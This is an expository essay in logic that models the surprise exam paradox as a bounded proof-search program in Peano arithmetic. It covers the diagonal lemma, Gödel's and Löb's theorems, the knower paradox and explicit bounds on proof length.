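# Bounded proof search and the surprise exam: what a limited program can prove about its own future behaviour

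## The surprise exam, the student program and the logic they need

In the surprise exam paradox, a puzzle in logic and epistemology, a teacher makes an announcement, a student seems to prove that it cannot come true, and then it comes true. In the five-day version, the teacher tells the student that there will be an exam on one day next week, Monday to Friday, and that the evening before the exam, the student will not know it is the next day.

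The student works backwards from the end of the week. If the exam were on Friday, the student would know by Thursday evening, because no other day would be left. That would break the announcement, so Friday is ruled out. If the exam were on Thursday, the student would know by Wednesday evening, having already ruled out Friday, so Thursday is ruled out too. The same reasoning rules out Wednesday, then Tuesday, then Monday. The student concludes that the teacher cannot give a surprise exam that week and stops studying. The teacher gives the exam on Wednesday, and the student is surprised.

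We call this reasoning the elimination argument. The exam took place and surprised the student, so something must be wrong with the argument or with the way the student uses it, but the bad step is hard to find.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Paradoxes* mentions German folktales from 1756 that contain this kind of backward elimination. D. J. O'Connor, the first philosopher to publish on the exam itself, sided with the student in 1948 and held that the announcement defeats itself. By the time Chow published *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox* in 1998, there were nearly a hundred papers on the problem, but no consensus on how to resolve it or the right way to state it.

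### A student who is a program

Chow recommends approaching any paradox by writing the argument out exactly, with every unclear term defined, before looking for the fault. In the surprise exam, the unclear term is "know", which logicians often replace with "prove". The student then knows the day of the exam if it follows logically from the announcement and the fact that no exam has happened yet. This standard is generous, because a proof may exist but be far too long for anyone to write down before the next morning.

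The student is a program, P, with a fixed and very large search limit N. Each evening P goes through every string of up to N symbols and checks which are proofs from the axioms of arithmetic. Among those, it looks for a proof that the announcement, together with the fact that no exam has come so far, implies an exam the next day. These statements can be expressed in arithmetic by representing the exam day as a number m from 1 to 5. Kritchman and Raz (2010), in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, write the student's information on Tuesday evening as m ≥ 3.

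P is deterministic, so the same input always leads to the same search and result. Anyone with enough time could run it in advance and see what it will find. The teacher can therefore claim only that P will not find a proof, which is weaker than claiming that no proof exists. There is some reason to hope that the puzzle changes when the student is a finite program like this. P will miss many things that follow from its axioms, so an exam might still be a surprise if its date follows from the axioms but P does not find the proof.

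In 1964 Michael Scriven imagined a similar contest between a Predictor, who has all the data, laws and computing capacity needed to foresee what others choose, and an Avoider, who has the same resources and wants above all to be unpredictable. Avoider repeats Predictor's calculation and then does something else. By this argument, if the teacher is Avoider and the student is Predictor, the teacher wins. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that Scriven had assumed too much. How much calculation Predictor needs depends on how much Avoider does, and vice versa, so there may be no amounts of calculation that would let both finish.

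That difficulty doesn't arise with P, because N is fixed before the week begins. P stops after its last string of N symbols whatever the teacher does, so a teacher with more time than P can watch a copy of it run to the end. The new difficulty is that the teacher tells P the forecast, which becomes a premise in P's search. The forecast therefore has to be true of a search that uses it.

### Peano arithmetic and the length of a proof

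P's axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has a symbol 0 for zero and a stroke ′ for "the next number", so 0′ is 1 and 0′′ is 2. A few axioms, including x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′, fix how the stroke, addition and multiplication work. PA also has induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property the language can express, so there are infinitely many, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes that checking whether a given sentence is one of them is a mechanical task.

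A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of them an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines by a fixed rule of logic. Here is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2, slightly abridged, since a fully formal one would spell out the logical steps as well:

1. 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, by the second axiom above
2. 0′ + 0 = 0′, by the first
3. 0′ + 0′ = 0′′, by putting line 2 into line 1

Without the numbering and comments, the proof has 13 + 7 + 9 = 29 symbols, and this count is what "the length of a proof" means here. A program can check such a proof line by line without understanding numbers, and it can find the proof by trying every string. With an alphabet of sixteen symbols, there are 16²⁹ strings of exactly 29 symbols, about 8 × 10³⁴, so nobody should expect to build P, but the argument only requires that the search ends.

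In the same style, a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 takes five lines and 65 symbols. A version of P with N = 29 would find a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 but not one that 2 + 2 = 4, although both statements follow from the same two axioms.

This is how P falls short of what philosophers call logical omniscience. A reasoner is logically omniscient if it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. In particular it then knows every theorem of its own logic, however long the proof. The standard systems of epistemic logic build this idealisation in, and Jaakko Hintikka, who founded the field, already saw the trouble in 1962: as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Logic* reports, he pointed out that a person may know one thing and fail to see that it entails another, especially when both are complicated. For P there is nothing subtle about the failure. PA has infinitely many theorems,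 and only finitely many strings have N symbols or fewer. Raising N moves the boundary outwards and never removes it. (What a theory of knowledge should do about limited reasoners is a separate matter, for later.)

### Sentences about proofs

The announcement concerns what a student can prove, but PA on its face is only about numbers. Kurt Gödel solved this by giving each sentence a number. Sider's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes an easy scheme in which each symbol has a number (0 gets 1, the stroke gets 2, the equals sign gets 5). A sentence's code is the product of the first primes, each raised to the number of the symbol in the matching position. The sentence 0 = 0 has the code 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430, and the false sentence 0 = 0′ has the code 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ × 7² = 119,070. Factoring the code recovers the sentence. A proof is a list of sentences, so it gets a code as well, and the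 statement "this list is a proof of that sentence" becomes a statement about two numbers, which PA can settle by calculation.

⌜A⌝ denotes the code of the sentence A. The provability predicate is the formula "some number codes a proof of the sentence with this code". Applied to ⌜A⌝, it expresses that PA proves A, and logicians abbreviate it □A. The bounded form □ₖA means that there is a proof of A at most k symbols long. □₂₉(1 + 1 = 2) is true by the count above, but □₈(1 + 1 = 2) is false because the sentence alone takes nine symbols when written with strokes.

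Checking every string of up to k symbols settles whether □ₖA is true. PA can reproduce that search, so it proves □ₖA whenever □ₖA is true and ¬□ₖA whenever it is false. PA also proves □A whenever A has a proof, but if A has no proof, no finite search can show that.

Three rules govern the unbounded box, and much of the later reasoning uses them. The sign ⊢ stands for "proves".

- If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
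- PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- PA ⊢ □A → □□A.

The first rule holds because a proof of A is a definite number that PA can check. The second holds because a proof of A → B and a proof of A can be put end to end, with B added as the last line. The third is the first rule carried out inside PA, which *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of lecture notes on logic, says takes about a dozen pages. None of the three rules involves proof length. The proof of □A will usually be longer than the proof of A, and how much longer matters for a program that stops at N symbols.

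### How a sentence can refer to itself

The elimination argument uses the announcement as a premise. To cross off Thursday, the student relies on having been told that the exam would be a surprise to someone who has heard exactly this announcement. A faithful version in arithmetic, which the next section builds, must therefore mention what follows from itself. In ordinary language this kind of self-reference looks suspicious. In arithmetic it is harmless, thanks to the diagonal lemma: for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that

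PA ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

In words, PA proves that D is true exactly if D's own code has the property A. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *The Diagonalization Lemma* takes less than a page, and it can be illustrated with the property "is even". Let B(x) be the formula "putting the numeral for x into the formula whose code is x gives a result whose code is even". Let k be the code of B(x), and let D be the sentence obtained by putting the numeral for k into B(x). Then D means that putting the numeral for k into the formula whose code is k gives a result whose code is even. That formula is B(x), and putting the numeral for k into it gives D, so D is true exactly if D's code is even.

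Every code in Sider's scheme is even, so D is true and the version with "odd" is false. Neither sentence is paradoxical. The lemma works for any property that the language can express, including "has no proof" and "is not among the sentences that the following program proves by Thursday evening".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that although the lemma makes D and A(⌜D⌝) provably equivalent, the two need not mean the same thing. Calling D a sentence "about itself" is a figure of speech. The equivalence is enough for a student who reasons by proof, since it lets the student replace either side with the other.

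### Contradictions, and where they sit

Every sentence follows from a contradiction. Suppose we have both "the exam is on Wednesday" and "the exam is not on Wednesday". The first implies that the exam is on Wednesday or Thursday. The second rules out Wednesday, so the exam is on Thursday. The same argument works with any other sentence in place of "the exam is on Thursday".

Let S be the announcement, written as a sentence of arithmetic. S is refutable if PA proves ¬S, its negation. PA can refute a sentence and still be consistent; it refutes 0 = 0′, for example. But PA together with a refutable S is inconsistent, so anyone who adds S to the axioms can derive every sentence. PA by itself then proves S → B for every sentence B, just as "if 0 = 1, then the exam is on Thursday" is true because its premise is false. Kritchman and Raz point out that, from a refutable announcement, the students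 can prove on Tuesday night that the exam is on Wednesday and can also prove that it is on Thursday.

If PA itself were inconsistent, it would prove every B, including 0 = 0′, without using the teacher's announcement. Hardly any mathematician believes that PA is inconsistent. When P finds a proof of "S implies an exam tomorrow" and another of "S implies an exam the day after", that is evidence against S, but not against the consistency of PA.

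### Two limits on what PA proves about itself

If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The sentence it cannot prove is ¬□(0 = 0′), which means that no proof in PA ends in 0 = 1. Logicians write this sentence as Con(PA).

If PA is consistent, then PA ⊬ Con(PA).

The crossed sign means "does not prove". The idea of the proof is to use a sentence G, provided by the diagonal lemma, for which PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove G, because it would then prove both □G and ¬□G. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove G, which is impossible if PA is consistent. The restriction applies only to proofs in PA. Set theory, a stronger system, proves that PA is consistent. A proof within PA would have been little reassurance anyway because, as *The Unprovability of Consistency*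 remarks, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

The theorem implies that a consistent PA never proves, of any sentence, that it has no proof in PA. An inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, so if there is even one sentence that PA does not prove, PA is consistent. Proving ¬□A for any A would therefore prove Con(PA), which the theorem rules out if PA is consistent. A student who reasons in PA and needs to establish "I shall not be able to prove that the exam is on Wednesday" therefore cannot do so, however obvious the statement may look from outside.

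Löb's theorem concerns the opposite thought, that whatever PA proves is true. One would expect PA to prove □A → A for every A. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does so only where it has no need to:

If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, a proof in PA of "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" would give a proof of the conjecture itself. The theorem also answered a question from Leon Henkin, who asked in 1952 whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability is provable, in contrast to Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent to its own unprovability. PA proves H ↔ □H, hence □H → H, and so by Löb's theorem it proves H. The second incompleteness theorem also follows, by taking A to be 0 = 0′. Con(PA) is the negation of □(0 = 0′), so if PA proves Con(PA),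 it also proves □(0 = 0′) → 0 = 0′, and therefore 0 = 0′.

Both theorems are about proofs of any length, but P searches only proofs of up to N symbols. Neither obstacle remains once proofs are limited to a definite length k. PA does prove ¬□₈(1 + 1 = 2), by checking every string of up to eight symbols. It also proves □ₖA → A for every sentence A and every particular number k. If some proof of A has at most k symbols, PA proves A, and if none does, PA proves ¬□ₖA. The implication follows in either case. So PA can prove facts about what P will fail to find that it cannot prove about a student with no limit on proof length. P can use these facts only if their proofs are short enough for it to find, and a proof that checks every string of N symbols is much too long.

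## The announcement as a statement about what can be proved

Before P's search limit comes into play, consider a student who has no limit and can find any proof that exists in PA. For this student, an exam is a surprise if no proof available the evening before shows that it will be the next day. The definition is incomplete until we decide which premises the proof may use. R. Shaw worked through the options in 1958, for a school with unbreakable rules. Sorensen (1982), in *Moore's Problem and the Prediction Paradox*, sets out the rules that Shaw tried:

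- Rule 1: an exam will take place on one day of the term.
- Rule 2: on the evening before the exam, the pupils cannot deduce from Rule 1 that it is the next day.
- Rule 3: on the evening before the exam, they cannot deduce this from Rules 1 and 2 either.

In a five-day week, Rules 1 and 2 exclude only Friday. On Wednesday evening, the pupils could predict a Thursday exam only by using Rule 2 to exclude Friday, but Rule 2 concerns only deductions from Rule 1, which allows both days. Rule 3 excludes Thursday, a fourth rule of the same kind excludes Wednesday, and so on. Excluding the whole week takes six rules.

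The student in the original puzzle has only one announcement and uses it at every step. Shaw therefore replaced the later rules with Rule 2*: on the evening before the exam, the pupils cannot deduce from Rule 1 and Rule 2* itself that the exam is the next day. The new rule excludes every day, and Shaw blamed its self-reference. Ardon Lyon objected that "This sentence is written in black ink" also refers to itself and is perfectly all right. The diagonal lemma supports Lyon, because it provides a sentence of arithmetic that refers to itself in the way Rule 2* does, and we can then check what follows from that sentence.

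### Writing the announcement in arithmetic

Frederic Fitch constructed such a sentence in 1964 for a two-day week, and Kritchman and Raz give a five-day version. Let m be a name for the number of the exam day, with no axioms about it, so that PA by itself leaves the day open. Let Day(i) be short for the sentence

S → (m ≥ i → m = i).

In words, the announcement and the fact that no exam has come before day i together imply an exam on day i. The announcement S then has to satisfy

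PA ⊢ S ↔ [1 ≤ m ≤ 5, and for each i from 1 to 5: □Day(i) → m ≠ i].

The first part of the announcement is the promise of an exam. The rest is the promise of surprise, which means that if PA proves Day(i), the exam is not on day i.

S appears on both sides because Day(i) contains it. To construct such a sentence, we start with a formula A(x) that doesn't mention S: "1 ≤ m ≤ 5, and for each i from 1 to 5, if PA proves the implication from the sentence with code x to 'm ≥ i → m = i', then m ≠ i". Writing A(x) in arithmetic requires calculating the code of an implication from the codes of its two halves, which is routine. The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence S for which PA ⊢ S ↔ A(⌜S⌝), and A(⌜S⌝) is the right-hand side above.

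### Five rounds of elimination

With S in this form, the elimination argument becomes an ordinary proof in PA.

1. S implies 1 ≤ m ≤ 5, so S and m ≥ 5 together imply m = 5. PA therefore proves Day(5).
2. Because PA proves Day(5), it also proves □Day(5). This is the first of the three rules for the box.
3. S implies □Day(5) → m ≠ 5. Combined with line 2, this gives PA ⊢ S → m ≠ 5.
4. S now implies 1 ≤ m ≤ 4, so S and m ≥ 4 imply m = 4. PA proves Day(4), then □Day(4), then S → m ≠ 4.
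5. S now implies 1 ≤ m ≤ 3. PA proves Day(3), then □Day(3), then S → m ≠ 3.
6. S now implies that m is 1 or 2. PA proves Day(2), then □Day(2), then S → m ≠ 2.
7. S now implies m = 1. PA proves Day(1), then □Day(1), then S → m ≠ 1.
8. S implies that m is one of the numbers from 1 to 5 and also that it is none of them. Hence PA ⊢ ¬S.

The student can complete all of this on the Sunday before the week begins. The formal proof uses only ordinary logic, the equivalence that defines S, and the step from a proof of Day(i) to a proof of □Day(i), which it applies five times. The informal argument seems to need further premises, such as that the student will still remember and believe the announcement on Thursday evening.

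Breitner (2026), in *The Surprise Paradox*, reproduced Fitch's two-day version in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The self-reference took some extra work because S has to appear inside a larger sentence whose code the announcement mentions. Breitner built a small theory of formulas with holes to handle this. The rest of the proof closely follows Fitch's numbered steps. As Breitner notes, the sentences for "the hanging is on the first day" and "the hanging is on the second day" can be any two sentences, so the refutation does not depend on facts about time or executions.

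### A refutation that treats all the days alike

The elimination proof gets longer with each extra day. There is a shorter way to refute S, which we can derive from the rules for the box and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. (Kritchman and Raz apply that theorem to a modified announcement and refute this one by elimination.)

Suppose that PA refutes S. Then it proves Day(i) for every i, because Day(i) begins with "if S" and anything follows from a sentence that PA refutes. But S implies that the exam is not on any day for which PA proves Day(i), so it would exclude all five days while also promising an exam. So if S is true, PA does not refute it. PA can carry out this reasoning itself:

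1. PA ⊢ ¬S → Day(i), for each i, by logic.
2. PA ⊢ □¬S → □Day(i), by the first two rules for the box.
3. PA ⊢ (S ∧ □¬S) → m ≠ i, for each i, by the definition of S.
4. PA ⊢ S → ¬□¬S, because S also implies that m is one of the five days.

Let PA + S be the theory with S added to the axioms of PA. It is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes S, so ¬□¬S expresses the consistency of PA + S. By line 4, PA + S proves its own consistency. The second incompleteness theorem also applies to PA + S, so PA + S is inconsistent and PA ⊢ ¬S. Löb's theorem gives the same result directly, since line 4 is equivalent to □¬S → ¬S.

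This argument treats each day independently and gives Friday no special role. It works the same way for one day or a thousand, and even if there is no last day. Suppose the teacher announces that there will be an exam on some future day, however distant, and that on the evening before it the student will be unable to prove from this announcement that the exam is the next day. The elimination argument cannot start because there is no last day to rule out, but PA still refutes the announcement.

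The argument only requires S to imply that at least one sentence does not follow from S. Any announcement that implies this about itself implies its own consistency with PA, so PA refutes it. Shaw's numbered rules avoid the problem because none of them implies that the whole list is consistent with PA. Rule 2 implies only that Rule 1 is, and Rule 3 only that Rules 1 and 2 are. Six of these rules are therefore consistent with PA in a ten-day term, where they allow an exam on any of the first five days. With Rule 2*, PA refutes the announcement however long the term is.

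G. C. Nerlich suggested in 1961 that the announcement resembles Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent to its own unprovability. If PA is consistent, G is true but PA does not prove it. S, however, implies that PA does not refute S, and PA does refute it. Its negation, ¬S, is more like Henkin's sentence. Each follows from its own provability, so PA proves both by Löb's theorem. Fitch developed Nerlich's idea but, as Sorensen reports, had to modify the announcement to obtain a sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute.

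### Why this is not a paradox in arithmetic

PA refutes S, so S is false if the axioms of PA are true. Suppose the exam is on Wednesday, so m = 3. Then the promise of an exam is true, so the promise of surprise must be false. It is false because PA refutes S and therefore proves Day(3).

Unlike the liar sentence, S does not turn out to be true if we assume it is false. The refutation of S supplies proofs of Day(1) to Day(5), and those proofs make the promise of surprise false whichever day the teacher chooses.

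The student has refuted the announcement as a whole but is wrong to conclude that there will be no exam. ¬S means only that either there is no exam that week or the exam is on a day i for which PA proves Day(i). PA proves Day(i) for all five days, so an exam on any of them is consistent with ¬S. PA also proves ¬S without any axiom about m, so ¬S gives no information about the date.

Many people find this unsatisfying because the teacher seems to have been right. Jonathan Bennett argued in a review of the papers by Shaw, Fitch and others that the announcement puzzles us because the exam does come as a kind of surprise, and that a treatment that leaves out what people know cannot deal with that. Chow replies that the students need the self-referential reading for their argument, but the teacher need not have meant it. The teacher seems to have kept a promise that the exam would surprise the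 students psychologically, but such a promise doesn't allow them to eliminate days.

A related complaint is that no puzzle would arise if the teacher had planned a surprise exam in secret, so the announcement must matter. Chow answers that announcing the exam changes what the words mean, because the teacher is now claiming that it will surprise even students who have been warned about it. The self-reference in S represents that change. This answer seems right, but it leaves open whether "prove" was a good replacement for "know", since a proof of the exam's day from a false announcement may not amount to knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several commentators think the replacement changes the subject and produces a variation on the liar paradox.

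Fitch also proposed a weaker announcement that the teacher could truthfully make. It counts an exam on the last day, Friday, as a surprise even if the student expects it, and requires unprovability only for exams on the other days. A Friday exam makes this announcement true whatever PA proves. The announcement therefore doesn't imply its own consistency, and the student cannot rule out Friday, so the elimination never starts. A Wednesday exam also makes it true, because Thursday and Friday are still possible on Tuesday evening.

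Lyon thought a sensible listener would understand the teacher in this way, with an unspoken "unless it is on the last day". Nerlich disagreed, citing the emergency stop in a driving test. The examiner must give the order when the driver doesn't expect it, even at the very end of the test. So people do use the strict notion of surprise, and Fitch's weaker announcement doesn't cover those cases.

### When the student's knowledge guarantees truth

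David Kaplan and Richard Montague took a different approach in 1960 by keeping the word "know". In their version, a judge sentences a prisoner to be hanged on one of two days. They found that the judge's decree was again merely impossible to fulfil. To get a real paradox, they added an escape clause, under which the decree also holds if the prisoner knows on Sunday that it is false. A refutation that gives the prisoner this knowledge therefore makes the decree true.

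The days are then unnecessary. Kaplan and Montague reduced their number to one and then to zero, which gives the knower paradox, a decree consisting only of the escape clause "the prisoner knows that this decree is false".

De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack’s Criteria*, give the derivation line by line. Let K(A) mean that the student knows A. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence D that is provably equivalent to K(¬D). The paradox needs three assumptions:

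- Truth: K(¬D) → ¬D. If the student knows ¬D, then ¬D is true.
- Knowledge of truth: the student knows the assumption just stated.
- Closure: if ¬D is derivable from that assumption, and the student knows the assumption, then the student knows ¬D.

Suppose D is true. Then the student knows ¬D, so by the truth assumption ¬D is true, which contradicts D. This proves ¬D from the truth assumption alone. The student knows that assumption, so by closure the student knows ¬D. But K(¬D) is equivalent to D, so we have proved both D and ¬D.

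If we replace knowledge with provability in PA, D is equivalent to □¬D. Closure still holds, by the first two rules for the box. The truth assumption becomes □¬D → ¬D, which is true as long as PA proves nothing false. Knowledge of truth fails, because it would require PA to prove □¬D → ¬D. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove ¬D. It would therefore also prove □¬D, and hence D, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

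Without that assumption there is no contradiction. The sentence ¬D is equivalent to its own unprovability, so it is a Gödel sentence. If PA is consistent, ¬D is true but unprovable, and D is false. The two cases differ because the knower can use "what I know is true" as a premise, whereas PA cannot in general prove the corresponding statement about its own theorems.

Montague later proved a more general result, which Petzolt (2008) states in *A Paradox Remains* for Robinson arithmetic (PA without induction). This theory becomes inconsistent if we add a predicate α, an axiom α(⌜A⌝) → A for each sentence A, and a rule that lets us infer α(⌜A⌝) whenever we have proved A. PA's own provability predicate obeys the rule, but PA does not prove all the corresponding axioms.

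We can add every sentence □A → A to PA as an axiom, and the result is consistent if PA's axioms are true. But the box still refers to proofs in the original PA. For example, the enlarged theory proves Con(PA) but not □Con(PA), because PA does not prove its own consistency. The contradiction returns only if the box also covers everything the enlarged theory proves.

Writers disagree about whether the knower paradox belongs with the surprise exam. James Cargile placed it in the liar family, because to say that someone knows a sentence is false is just to say that it is false and that someone knows this. Chow decided it was a separate paradox and removed papers that dealt only with the knower from his bibliography of the surprise exam.

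The knower paradox applies even to students with limited powers of reasoning. Nobody knows everything that follows from what they know, so closure is implausible as a general assumption, but Chow points out that the paradox needs it only for one explicitly given proof. The derivation by de Vos and colleagues reaches ¬D in its first five lines, which a student can read and understand. Giving up logical omniscience is therefore not enough to avoid the paradox.

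A student with a search limit of k symbols also has an advantage over the unlimited student, because PA proves □ₖA → A for every sentence A. If D is now equivalent to □ₖ¬D, then PA does prove ¬D. There is still no contradiction if PA is consistent, because every proof of ¬D is then longer than k symbols.

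## What it costs to prove facts about one's own proof search

P can use a fact about its own search, such as □ₖA → A, only if PA proves it in at most N symbols. The length of the proof depends on whether the search succeeds or fails. A proof of success can simply exhibit what the search finds, while a proof of failure has to account for every string the search checks, unless a general argument covers them all at once.

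### Exhibiting a proof and simulating a search

The sentence 1 + 1 = 2 has a proof of 29 symbols. To prove □₂₉(1 + 1 = 2) in PA, we can write down the code of this proof, check it line by line, and conclude that a proof exists, without going through all 16²⁹ strings of 29 symbols. We call the length of the resulting proof the quotation cost, and write it as q(k) when the quoted proof has k symbols.

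The quotation cost depends on how PA writes numbers. Suppose each of the sixteen symbols has a four-digit binary code, so that the 29-symbol proof becomes a string of 116 binary digits. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, turns such a string into a number by putting a 1 in front and reading the result in binary. The number is at least 2¹¹⁶, or about 8 × 10³⁴, and in strokes it would take that many symbols. An earlier handbook chapter, Pudlák (1998), *The Lengths of Proofs*, avoids the problem with numerals that follow the binary digits. The number 13, which is 1101 in binary, becomes

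1 + 2 × (0 + 2 × (1 + 2 × 1)),

with 0′ for 1 and 0′′ for 2. This is an ordinary expression of PA, and each binary digit adds at most nine symbols, so the code of the 29-symbol proof takes about a thousand.

Pudlák shows that, with these numerals, the quotation cost is at most polynomial, meaning that q(k) stays below some fixed power of k. He describes the run of a proof-checking program as a string of bits. The run is correct if the string satisfies certain conditions, each involving only a few bits. There are only polynomially many conditions, and PA can verify them one by one.

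In practice, q(k) may be smaller. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, expects but does not prove that q(k) is roughly proportional to k for real theorem provers. A code for a sequence need not be much longer than the sequence. If each line of a proof also names the earlier lines it uses, a checker only has to compare strings, which takes time proportional to their length. If the lines don't name their premises, the checker has to search for them, and q(k) could be closer to k².

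The direct way to prove ¬□ₖA is to simulate the search and check every string of up to k symbols, because no single string can show that the search fails. For k = 8 there are about 4.6 billion strings, and each further symbol multiplies the number by sixteen. For k = N, such a proof is far too long for P to find.

The same difficulty arises for a student who wants to predict which proof P will find first. Producing a proof shows that the search succeeds, but an earlier string might also be a proof, so the student has to rule out all the earlier strings.

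General arguments can sometimes replace the simulation. No proof of 1 + 1 = 2 has eight symbols, because the sentence alone is longer than that, and showing this takes a few lines instead of 4.6 billion checks. A more widely useful argument applies when PA refutes A. Joining a proof of A to the refutation would give a proof of a contradiction, so if no proof of a contradiction exists up to a certain length, no proof of A exists up to a slightly smaller length. The premise that no proof of at most k symbols ends in a contradiction is a finite consistency statement, written Con(k). If Con(k) has a short proof, the student can predict many failures without simulation.

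### Rules for combining bounded proofs

The three rules for the unbounded box have bounded counterparts, which Critch uses in this form:

- If PA proves A in k symbols, then PA proves □ₖA in at most q(k) symbols.
- PA ⊢ □ₖ(A → B) → (□ⱼA → □ₖ₊ⱼ₊ₜB), where t is a constant.
- PA ⊢ □ₖA → □ₕ□ₖA, where h = q(k).

The constant t covers the extra length from joining the two proofs and adding B at the end. It doesn't depend on the length of B because Critch's proof system allows abbreviations, which let a short name stand for a long sentence. Without abbreviations, we also have to add the length of B.

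Critch also needs a rule for general statements. If PA proves "for all x, A(x)" in j symbols, then it proves A(k) for each number k in at most 2j + log₂k symbols, plus a constant. A short general proof therefore gives short proofs about very large numbers, as long as their binary numerals are short enough to write.

Here is an example with invented lengths. Let A be 1 + 1 = 2, which has a proof of 29 symbols, and let B be 2 = 1 + 1, which takes nine symbols to write without abbreviations. Suppose that PA proves A → B in 100 symbols and that q(k) = 10k. Writing B after the proofs of A and A → B gives a proof of B with 29 + 100 + 9 = 138 symbols. PA then proves □₁₃₈B in at most 1,380 symbols, and □₁₃₈₀□₁₃₈B in at most 13,800.

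Joining proofs adds their lengths, but each further box multiplies the length by ten. A student with N = 2,000 can find the proof of B and a proof that B has a 138-symbol proof. The rules don't guarantee that it can find a proof of the next statement in the series. Even so, quoting a proof takes far less computation than simulating the search, since there are about 10¹⁶⁶ strings of 138 symbols.

If the length of P's proof of A is close to the limit of N symbols, quoting that proof takes more than N symbols. P can then find a proof of A without being able to prove, by this method, that it will. If quoting a proof of k symbols takes 10k symbols, P is guaranteed to be able to predict its own success only for sentences with proofs of up to about N/10 symbols.

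### A program that does the opposite of what PA proves about it

The bounded version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if PA is consistent, it has no proof of Con(k) that is very short compared with k.

One proof of this uses a program R that looks for proofs about its own output. R checks every string of up to j symbols to see whether it is a PA proof of "R prints something" or of "R prints nothing". As soon as R finds one, it does the opposite of what was proved and halts. If it finds no such proof, it halts without printing. The diagonal lemma lets R's definition refer to R.

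Suppose PA proves Con(k) in c symbols. We choose j somewhat larger than c and suppose k is larger than the length of a proof that simulates R's whole search.

1. Suppose R finds a proof. R then does the opposite of what the proof says. PA can prove what R actually does by simulating its run, which takes a number of symbols exponential in j. The simulation contradicts the proof that R found, and together the two are shorter than k symbols.
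2. So if R finds a proof, Con(k) is false. PA can prove this implication in few symbols. It only has to show that the simulation exists and how long it can be, without writing it out.
3. PA proves Con(k) in c symbols. Together with the implication, this gives a proof that R finds nothing and therefore prints nothing. The new proof is only slightly longer than c.
4. Since j is larger than this, the new proof is one of the strings that R checks. R therefore finds a proof, whether this one or an earlier one.
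5. By step 1, PA is inconsistent.

The first step needs only the consistency of PA, because the proof that R finds would contradict a second proof, the simulation. It isn't enough that R would make the proved statement false, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. For example, if PA is consistent, so is the theory that adds ¬Con(PA) to its axioms, and that theory proves a false sentence.

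Another objection is that the theorem excludes only proofs that were already impossible, because the numeral for k is too long to fit in them. If j is 1,000, R checks about 16¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, so k has to be larger than 2⁴⁰⁰⁰. The binary numeral for k then has over 4,000 digits and can't appear in a proof of Con(k) with fewer than 1,000 symbols.

The objection is right about numerals, but a formula of PA can also describe a number without writing out its digits. PA has no symbol for powers, but a fixed formula can define them, so "2 to the power 4,000" has a short description in PA. *Goedel's Second* (Friedman 2017) explicitly requires, for a bounded theorem of this kind, that k have a description whose length is negligible compared with k.

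### The same argument with explicit lengths

We can also make k small enough that its numeral causes no trouble. Simulating R makes the proof exponentially long. If we replace R with a sentence that states only that it has no proof up to a certain length, we can refute that sentence by exhibiting one such proof, and the refutation needs only the extra length required to quote it.

To count exactly, suppose every proof begins and ends with a bracket, and joining two proofs adds two symbols for a new outer pair. Replacing a variable x by the number j takes l(j) + 6 symbols, where l(j) is the length of the numeral for j.

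The diagonal lemma gives a formula G(x), with a free variable x, for which PA proves

G(x) ↔ ¬□ₓG(x).

G(x) is true if and only if G(x) has no proof of x symbols or fewer. Let a be the length of the proof of this equivalence.

1. Suppose that G(x) has a proof of at most x symbols. Joining it to the equivalence gives a proof of ¬□ₓG(x) with at most x + a + 2 symbols.
2. Quoting the proof of G(x) gives a proof of □ₓG(x) with at most q(x) symbols.
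3. Joining the results of steps 1 and 2 gives a contradiction with at most q(x) + x + a + 4 symbols.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning for a variable x, in a proof of some fixed length b. We now replace x by a number j and let k = q(j) + j + a + 4. PA then proves, in b + l(j) + 6 symbols, that □ⱼG(j) implies the negation of Con(k).
5. Suppose that PA proves Con(k) in c symbols. It then proves ¬□ⱼG(j) in c + b + l(j) + 8 symbols.
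6. The equivalence for the number j takes a + l(j) + 6 symbols. Joining it to the result of step 5 gives a proof of G(j) with c + a + b + 2l(j) + 16 symbols.
7. If this length is at most j, then □ⱼG(j) is true and PA proves it by quotation. But PA also proves ¬□ⱼG(j), by step 5, so PA is inconsistent.

If PA is consistent, every proof of Con(k) therefore has more than j − a − b − 2l(j) − 16 symbols. For example, if a = 1,000, b = 5,000, j = 1,000,000 and l(j) = 200, and quotation multiplies lengths by ten, then k is 11,001,004 and every proof of Con(k) has more than 993,584 symbols. Apart from the constant terms, this lower bound is about k/11. The numeral for k has only 24 binary digits.

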